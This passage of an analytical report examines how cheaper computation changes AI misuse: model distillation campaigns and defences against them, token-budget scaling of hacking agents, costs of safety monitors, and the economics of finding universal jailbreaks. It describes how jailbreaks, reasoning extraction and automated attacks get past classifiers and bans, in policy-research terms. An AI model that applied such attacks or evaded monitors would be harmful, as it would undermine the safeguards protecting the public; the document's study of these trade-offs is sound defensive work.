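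For DeepSeek's early models, the published evidence doesn't support the agencies' strongest claim. Anthropic first attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At 2,000 tokens each, these would contain 300 million tokens, less than a tenth of what it takes to distil R1. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so it can only have helped with later versions. DeepSeek may have taken more from other providers, or from Anthropic without Anthropic noticing.

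The case is stronger for 2026. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks in July come to 24 billion tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert also argues that Claude's skill at long tasks with tools made it much more valuable to distil than earlier versions, though he expected that advantage to fade within months.

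A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data, but only the accused companies have the data and the full training recipe. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure the gain from a campaign.

### Money, access or detection

Lack of money did not hold the accused companies back. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At the example's price, a trillion output tokens would cost $15 million.

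Access restrictions have been a weak barrier to copying models on general sale. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, but Uren describes a profitable grey market. Its customers include students, professors and programmers, who would keep it in business even if AI companies stopped buying. Access restrictions seem to work better when a developer keeps a model off general sale, though the developer then loses revenue from the customers it excludes. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use.

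The largest measured effect comes from detecting distillers and limiting what they can learn. Distillers particularly want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Anthropic now restricts access to the full reasoning, uses classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and charges for many of the requests it blocks.

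Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that such measures cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. If a distiller spends as much as before and gets a tenth to a hundredth of the data, each useful example costs 10 to 100 times as much. The $390,000 campaign would then cost between $3.9 million and $39 million. This increase more than offsets a fivefold fall in token prices.

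That estimate may overstate how well the defence works, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. The 71.8% score also shows that a student model still learns a good deal from summaries. Distillers can also switch to other models. By Anthropic's account, Z.ai gave up on copying Claude Fable's cyber abilities and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, because its employees judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The defence also affects ordinary customers, since some developers have to update their software and the classifiers wrongly block up to one harmless request in a thousand.

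Needing fewer examples would help a distiller more against these defences than either of the other two kinds of efficiency gain. Cheaper tokens only lower the bill, but a campaign with a tenth as many examples also needs less access and gives the provider less traffic to notice. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains in ability with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

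### The April memorandum and what followed

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", its term for this kind of unauthorised copying. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes it as the first major American response to the industry's complaints. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. He promised to share information with developers, help them detect extraction, and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. He also conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times).

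The memorandum imposed no penalties. Uren mocked the promise to "explore" measures and doubted that anything short of an outright ban would shut down the grey market. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy research institute IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms and for rules on access to advanced chips, which a distiller needs to train on what it collects. In June, Fortune (2026) noted that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

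The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The September advisory gave AI companies more of the work, calling on them to share intelligence and subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

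Sanctions would raise the cost of copying in a way that cheaper tokens can't offset, but they could also hurt the United States. China's Ministry of Commerce has threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies over distillation. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals the most consequential possible retaliation, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself.

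## How efficiency raises what can be drawn out of a model

Anyone who has bought, downloaded or copied a model still has to get good work out of it. Better prompts and tools help, and falling prices let users run the model for longer on each task or have it make more attempts.

### Two hours or fourteen

Testers stop a model at some limit on tokens, steps, time or money, so every score describes what the model can do within that limit. AISI measures hacking skill by a "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

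The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two because it is an extrapolation. The longest task in the test suite takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* But AISI also found that tasks that take a person longer require more tokens: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

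When tokens get cheaper, people can afford to use more of them on a task. Someone with $25 to spend gets 2.5 million tokens at $10 per million and 50 million at 50 cents per million. If AISI's estimates hold, the lower price alone would let that person go from two-hour tasks to 14-hour tasks with the same model. A safety test run at 2.5 million tokens would then be out of date.

### Compute-equivalent gain

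An earlier way to value better prompts, tools and scaffolds was to ask how much extra training would have had the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
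2. Add the improvement and measure again.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to reach the higher score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The developers of Toolformer fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The model then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the tools improved the smaller model's results on these tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

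Davidson and colleagues sorted such improvements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolds | An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | over 10 | none | 80 times |
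| Choosing between answers | A second model rates 100 candidate solutions | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the improvements they reviewed raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They estimated that GPT-4's training computation cost around $50 million, 1% of which would be about $500,000.

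Cheaper tokens help most with methods that improve answers but multiply their cost. If generating an answer costs a cent and rating it costs about the same, generating and rating 100 candidates costs about $2. If prices fall tenfold, it costs 20 cents, which many more people would pay for a better answer.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers rather than running experiments. They could often give only a lower bound, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also apply to a narrower range of tasks than those from more training. A calculator, for example, helps with sums but not with translation. The 2023 figures cannot be added to the scores of current models, because developers have already built in some of the techniques. Reasoning models, for instance, work step by step without a special prompt.

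### Fifty attempts for the price of ten

The simplest way to spend more on a model is to let it try again. Researchers report the result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one task, they run the model n times, count the successes c, and work out how often a random choice of k runs would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of 12 runs succeed, pass@1 is 17% and pass@3 is 45%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

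Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that this average often follows a simple curve:

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Both a and b are negative. The value of a fixes the success rate of a single attempt, while b determines how quickly further attempts raise it. With the invented values a = −1.2 and b = −0.4, one attempt succeeds 30% of the time. Someone with $10 to spend would do as follows:

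| Price per attempt | Attempts | Chance of success |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1.00 | 10 | 62% |
| $0.20 | 50 | 78% |
| $0.04 | 250 | 88% |

The first fivefold drop in price adds 16 percentage points and the second adds only 10. If every task were equally hard, with a 30% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would solve 97% of them. The actual curve is flatter because a benchmark mixes tasks the model nearly always solves with tasks it almost never solves, and most of the extra attempts go to the second group.

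Many attempts can make up for a weaker model. Brown and colleagues tested an open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on the bugs in SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%.

### Five ways to improve an agent for $36

How much could an attacker with very little money improve a hacking agent? Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested this at Princeton with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, in an existing scaffold. They used three sets of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system or program. They allowed no help from experts or stronger models, and tried five methods:

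- running the agent again from the start
- allowing more rounds of commands in each run
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent's working procedure

They compared all five on 36 InterCode CTF challenges, taken from a competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt. With eight hours on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36, the best method raised the success rate to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. At the earlier rental rate of $2 an hour, the same computing would cost $16.

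Rewriting the instructions worked best. It takes only one extra call to the model per attempt, and each new attempt can avoid the previous mistake. Ordinary repeated attempts start afresh each time, so pass@k understates what an attacker can achieve. (Wei and colleagues also describe their results with the curve above, but their printed formula has one minus sign too many, which would make success fall as attempts increase.)

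One method can reduce the gain from another. Fine-tuning an agent on just 33 successful runs improved its results for any number of attempts, but training for twice as long made the attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less. The benefit of allowing more rounds was also limited, because the agent sometimes kept repeating the same command.

An attacker can easily retry an attack only if they can reset the target. A program on the attacker's own computer can be attacked a thousand times without changing, but a login page may lock the account after five failures. Against such a page, the attacker may get only one run and has to improve the agent beforehand, perhaps on a copy of the target. Wei and colleagues found that this preparation takes much more computation, so a small compute budget achieves less. AI models differ in the same way. An attacker can fully reset a downloaded model,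 but the provider of a hosted model can close an account after a few suspicious requests.

Developers and governments have tested models with different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list 12 attempts for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 10 for the joint British and American government test of OpenAI's o1. On the invented curve above, the same model would score 64% with 12 attempts and 74% with 30. Only the o1 test varied the number of rounds, and none of the three tests tried the other methods.

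The 40% gain is unlikely to carry over to current models. It was measured on 36 easy challenges, each of which counts for almost three percentage points, using an older model that failed many of them at first. A model that solves nearly all of them on its first attempt has little room to improve.

### The same score for 13% of the tokens

Better scaffolds let a model do more with the same tokens. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model, including its instructions and the tool it uses to run commands. The new scaffold reached a 25% success rate on a set of cyber tasks with around 13% of the tokens the old one needed. With both limited to 2.5 million tokens, it scored nearly 10 percentage points higher.

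If the old scaffold used $100 of tokens, the new one would use $13, or $2.60 if token prices fell fivefold. Building the new scaffold would cost more than the tokens. One person working 80 hours at $60 an hour would cost $4,800, so at the original token prices the savings would cover the labour only after about 55 uses. An attacker who can copy a finished scaffold avoids most of that expense.

Scaffolds may matter less than they used to. On SWE-bench, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, but that the gap has since narrowed. Newer models may depend less on scaffolds, or the benchmark may have become too easy to show the difference.

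### Larger budgets in 2026

In most tests from 2026, hacking performance was still rising at token budgets far above the usual limits. The Decoder reports that in a study by Lyptus Research, the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security-testing company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

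That study also found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. At fixed prices, an attacker who wants steady improvement must keep doubling the budget. If prices halve instead, the attacker gets the next improvement for the same money. A single run with the 50-million-token limit already cost only around $10 on average and under $60 at most, probably in part because of caching discounts.

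Larger limits can still waste money on runs that have already gone wrong and won't recover. Irregular therefore proposes measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the limit rises, this figure tends to fall at first because more runs have time to finish, and then to climb because runs that won't succeed continue for longer.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) give figures for the rising part of that curve in *Beyond Success Rate*. They ran the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash three times on each of 39 challenges from Cybench, a harder capture-the-flag benchmark. The model succeeded in 76.1% of runs with a limit of $0.80 per run, and in 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Raising the limit increased the total cost from $30.43 to $48.88 and the number of successes from about 89 to 101. Each extra success therefore cost about $1.50, compared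 with an average of 34 cents at the lower limit.

Not every model benefits from a larger token budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no improvement.

Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens. AISI estimates that for models released over the past year, progress in cyber time horizons looks about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The limit on tokens or turns can also change how two models compare. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6 Sol led another model on an exploit-writing test at the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600.

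A new model can also need fewer tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper even at identical token prices. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's simulated networks are easier than many real ones because nobody defends them and the model already has access when it starts.

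Spending more doesn't help when a model refuses. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, while DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none. Cheaper tokens therefore most directly increase the hacking ability of models with weak safeguards.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) expects the supply of tokens to replace the number of hackers as the main limit on how much hacking a state or group can do. Heelan's agents, built on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. If the prediction is right, attackers will replace skilled labour with tokens. Tokens will then make up a larger share of an attack's total cost, so falling token prices will reduce that cost by more.

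### When nobody can check the answer

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Fifty answers to a question may be no better than a single guess if one is correct but no one can tell which. Hacking largely avoids this problem because, as Wei points out in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. Many other tasks have no such signal, or only an unreliable one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes that software tests and model judges both accept some wrong answers.

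An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Correct answers accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 1% | 10 | about 50 | 17% |

When each attempt takes less compute, a model can sooner reach an answer that the checker accepts, but that answer is no more likely to be correct. The checker is also least reliable on hard problems, where a model needs the most attempts.

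*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured the value of feedback by letting six models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. On the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

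The gains without feedback look better than they would be in practice. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, while a real user would have to pick one. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. But in a small pilot, using a language model to choose between the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Newer models also depend less on separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On average, the ten short runs did better on all five benchmarks, but their advantage was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run. An attacker can therefore use cheaper tokens for a longer run, even against a target that allows only one attempt, provided the agent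 can test its work as it goes.

Extra tokens help much less when a model can't test its work. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, none of the six models improved noticeably beyond 16,000 tokens. Someone who jailbreaks a model for help with a laboratory procedure faces a similar problem. A judge model can tell whether the reply complied with the request, but finding out whether the procedure works may require an experiment, and cheaper tokens don't reduce the equipment or time that takes.

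## How much defenders gain from the same research

Efficiency research also helps defenders. With it, a company needs less computation to run monitors that block harmful exchanges, attack its own models to find weaknesses, train its models on those attacks, and let them reason for longer before they answer. But a saving of the same size doesn't help attackers and defenders equally.

### From 23.7% to about 1%

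Researchers have measured the cost of monitors more carefully than that of other defenses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two monitors that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One read the user's prompt, and the other read Claude's reply as it appeared and could cut it off. Both were language models trained on examples that another model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

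With the monitors, Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. The monitors added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the monitoring stronger and then much cheaper:

1. They had one monitor read the prompt and reply together, because some replies look harmless on their own. This cost 50% more.
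2. They put a smaller monitor in front of it, which read everything and passed on only about 10% of traffic.
3. They replaced the smaller monitor with a probe, which scores numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its reply.

A probe multiplies each of those numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion FLOPs per token, or 21,000 times as many.

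The table compares the four systems. A flaw counts as high-risk if one attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about such weapons. The first row shows a version of the 2025 design that the team tuned to refuse less often.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and reply monitors | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
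| One monitor for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small monitor, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a monitor | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0.

General efficiency research produced part of this saving. Switching to a newer small model and a better-optimised serving system cut the main monitor's cost by a factor of three. Prompt caching also lets the monitor follow a growing reply without reprocessing the whole conversation each time. The probe cut the system's cost by a further factor of eight, but attackers can't use one against a closed model because they can't see its internal numbers.

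The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The team also changed the questions and the rewards between tests. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts using automated tools outside the programme found some for the version without a probe.

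### Attacking one's own model

Sharma and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks, asked it to invent new ones, and used the results to train the monitors. When tokens are cheaper, defenders can generate more of these examples for the same money. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to improve its safeguards for GPT-5.6, and added monitors that read the model's internal numbers. Its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques.

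A developer can search for jailbreaks more cheaply than an outsider can, because it pays the cost of running the model instead of the list price and doesn't risk having its accounts banned. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the developer missed, so the developer has to find and fix as many as possible.

Longer reasoning is a more expensive defence. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, which suggests that models resist attacks better when they use more computation per reply. If a model adds 500 tokens of reasoning to a 500-token reply, its output costs twice as much. A company might pay that for suspicious requests, but probably not for every customer question about a delivery.

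### Every request against one success

An invented example shows why equal savings can favour the attacker. A company answers 100 million requests a month at a cost of one cent each, or $1 million in total. Its monitor adds 1% to that cost. An attacker pays two cents per attempt, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

| | Monitor, per month | Attacker, per jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Today | $10,000 | $200 |
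| Computation ten times cheaper | $1,000 | $20 |
| Also a monitor ten times as large | $10,000 | $20 to $200 |

The company pays for its monitor even in months without attacks, while the attacker pays only for attempts and can stop after one success. If the attacker shares a universal jailbreak with 1,000 people, today's cost works out to 20 cents per person.

When computation gets ten times cheaper, the company and the attacker both pay a tenth as much. The company could already afford its monitor, which still adds 1% to its costs, but people who couldn't spend $200 on a jailbreak may be able to spend $20. The company could spend its savings on a larger monitor, but the jailbreak would cost $200 again only if that monitor took ten times as much computation to fool.

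The example leaves out what the company can do about failed attempts. Suppose it bans an account after 50 blocked requests, and a new account costs the attacker $5. To make 10,000 attempts, the attacker then needs 200 accounts, which cost $1,000. That is five times today's token bill, and it doesn't fall when computation gets cheaper.

The company can also patch a jailbreak once it finds one, which stops everyone who was sharing it. If patches take a week, the attacker has to pay for a new jailbreak every week. The company sees all its traffic, so it can notice that 30 accounts are sending variations of the same strange prompt, even if each account sends only a few.

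OpenAI uses several of these methods. Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, its monitors take account of earlier conversations, and a team responds to new jailbreaks around the clock. These measures also affect honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people who defend computer systems.

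A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the science test GPQA with each of two jailbreaks that disguise the request and the reply. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between these scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

### When both sides double their computation

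Howe and colleagues measured how much harder a model becomes to attack when its developer spends more on defence. They mostly tested classifiers, the type of model that companies use as monitors. The six classification tasks were:

- detecting spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
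- finding the longer of two words

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open models built for research, in sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the tasks, and on whether the models would answer harmful requests. In the attacks, the attacker's software chose text at random or by searching, and added it to the prompt.

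Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, gradient-guided search fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 124 million.

The attacker's success rate rose smoothly with computation. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line:

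log(ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)) = a × log κ + b

Here ρ is the success rate, κ is the computation the attacker uses, and a and b depend on the model and the attack. The odds of success are ρ ÷ (1 − ρ). If a is 1, doubling the computation doubles the odds, which raises a 2% success rate to 3.9% and a 50% success rate to 67%.

Howe and colleagues then defended the models with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks a model, trains it to answer the attacked examples correctly, and repeats the process. Each round added 200 new attacks. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

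This adversarial training took little computation compared with building the model. On spam, one attack succeeded half the time using a millionth of the computation that had gone into the Pythia model's original training. After adversarial training that used ten times as much computation as the attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The attacker has to repeat the attack for each email, while the developer trains the model against it only once, using as much computation as attacking ten emails.

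Extra computation still helped the attacker more. For each model size, Howe and colleagues compared the computation spent on adversarial training with the computation an attacker then needed to succeed 2% of the time. The relationship was roughly

attack computation needed ∝ (defence computation)^s

with s below 1 at every size. If s were 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would make the attack only 10 times as expensive.

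Falling prices have the same effect if both sides keep their budgets. If computation gets ten times cheaper, each side can buy ten times as much. With s at 0.5, the attacker would need only 3.2 times as much as before for the same success rate and could use the rest to succeed more often.

Larger models improved the defender's position. Training them to the same level of robustness took more computation, but so did attacking them. If that trend continued far enough, attacking would take more computation than defending. But this is an extrapolation from models with at most 11.6 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models.

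The balance also depends on which methods each side uses. Training against gradient-guided search protected models from a weaker attack, but it gave little reliable protection when the attacker put the added text in a very different part of the prompt. Defenders could use less compute by changing the model's internal numbers directly instead of searching for text. Howe and colleagues think this might shift the balance towards the defender. They didn't test monitors, bans or patches alongside adversarial training, although a company would normally use several defences together.

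### Ten minutes, then seven hours

Breaking the best-defended systems now takes more expert time, even though computation has become cheaper. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first, and over seven hours on the second.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn up to $195,000 a year. The top salary works out to about $97 an hour over 2,000 working hours. At that rate, the labour cost of one jailbreak rose from about $16 to $680. A lower token price wouldn't change either figure.

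Part of the increase arose because the expert could use an already public attack on the first system but needed a new one for the second. If someone published the new attack, other people might apply it within minutes, as long as the developer hadn't fixed the weakness.

The protection is also uneven. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, who leads AISI's red team, gave two more comparisons:

| What AISI compared | Easier case | Harder case |
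|---|---:|---:|
| Systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", but the differences are large, and AISI attributes them mainly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards. Differences in the models' GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack in data from a public attack competition. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but it still sees value in delaying misuse because the delay gives society time to adapt.

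Timings from 2026 are also in hours. In May, The New York Times reported that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology, perhaps because OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards. But the figures come from different models, and Davies's category covered more than hacking. In Cunningham and colleagues' paid tests of their final system, the one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find.

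These figures may understate how much safeguards have improved. Davies says the team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress, so a system that takes six hours to break in 2026 may be better defended than one that took six hours in 2025.

### Replacing expert hours with computation

If software can do the expert's work, the attacker pays for tokens, which get cheaper, instead of the expert's time. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards for a few hundred dollars per system.

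That figure leaves out the labour of building the software. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the UK AI Security Institute's help. At $97 an hour, four 40-hour weeks come to about $15,500, or $155 per target for an attacker who can reuse the software on 100 targets. The institute withheld its code and some details to stop others from skipping this work.

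AI could also reduce the development labour. Research agents have already built attacks that outperform human designs, and models are getting cheaper to use for related expert work. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Irregular reports that the average cost per success on a set of long hacking tasks was 2.7 times lower than with GPT-5.4. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, so most of the saving seems to have come from fewer failures rather than cheaper attempts. Designing jailbreaks is a different task from hacking, but similar progress in jailbreak design would lower the labour cost even if token prices stayed the same.

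Automation also makes an attack easier to notice. The institute's attack sent hundreds of thousands of queries to each system from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. On ordinary accounts, repeated flags would probably have led to bans. The institute therefore recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each exchange separately.

Under the hypothetical rule of one ban per 50 blocked requests, 500,000 blocked requests would get 10,000 accounts banned. Those accounts would cost the attacker $50,000, regardless of the price of tokens.

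## How cryptography plans for falling attack costs

Cryptographers have had to plan for cheaper computing since the 1970s. They assume that every cipher will become cheaper to attack, so they estimate what an attack will cost in future years and try to replace the cipher before too many people can afford to attack it.

### One more bit

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits. In an exhaustive search, an attacker tries every possible key until one turns the scrambled message back into readable text. A key of b bits has 2^b possible values, and on average the attacker finds the right one halfway through, after about 2^(b−1) attempts. Each added bit therefore doubles the work of the search, but it adds hardly any work for someone who already has the key.

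If the price of computing halves, designers can restore the old cost of the attack by adding one bit to the key.

### The 56-bit key

The US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), introduced in 1977, had a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities. That same year, engineers started estimating the price of a machine that could search them all. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) lists the main estimates before 1998, and *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives the figures for a machine that was actually built. The last column converts each price to the price of a machine that would find a key in one day on average.

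| Year | Machine | Price | Average search | Price for a one-day search |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1977 | First proposal | $20 million | 12 hours | $10 million |
| 1980 | Corrected proposal | $50 million | 2 days | $100 million |
| 1993 | Detailed design by Mike Wiener | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $146,000 |
| 1998 | Working machine | $220,000 | 4.5 days | $990,000 |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built the 1998 machine in less than a year. EFF reported that the machine tested more than 88 billion keys per second and solved a public challenge in 56 hours. At that speed, it had tested only about a quarter of the keys, so it found the right one sooner than average. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, most of the budget went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost less. According to EFF (1999), the machine and nearly 100,000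 ordinary PCs solved another challenge in January 1999 in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

The earlier cost predictions were right that DES would come within reach of small organisations, but Dr. Dobb's Journal was too generous in calling them "dead-on". The corrected proposal was ten times as expensive as the first for the same search, and the 1998 machine did less per dollar than Wiener's design. Lenstra and Verheul calculate that the 1998 machine was about 24 times slower than the price trend implied, and attribute this to its small scale. By 2012, according to WordDisk's *Deep Crack*, a cloud service let members of the public recover a DES key in about 24 hours.

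Published estimates may also lag behind what secret agencies can do. Lenstra and Verheul tell a story that after Wiener presented the 1993 design at a conference, someone offered him a similar machine that was already five years old, at 85% of the price.

### A key size for the year 2020

Lenstra and Verheul turned this experience into a method for choosing key sizes decades ahead. They started from a judgement that DES was secure enough for commercial use in 1982, then asked how long a key would have to be in a later year to give the same protection. Their default assumptions were:

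- The computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years, as the US gross national product had done.
- Nobody finds a better attack than exhaustive search on a cipher of the same type as DES. If someone does, users switch to another cipher.
- Better algorithms halve the work of attacking RSA, a widely used system of a different type, every 18 months.

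For a cipher like DES, the minimum key size in year y is

key bits = 56 + (y − 1982) × (12 ÷ 18 + 1 ÷ 10)

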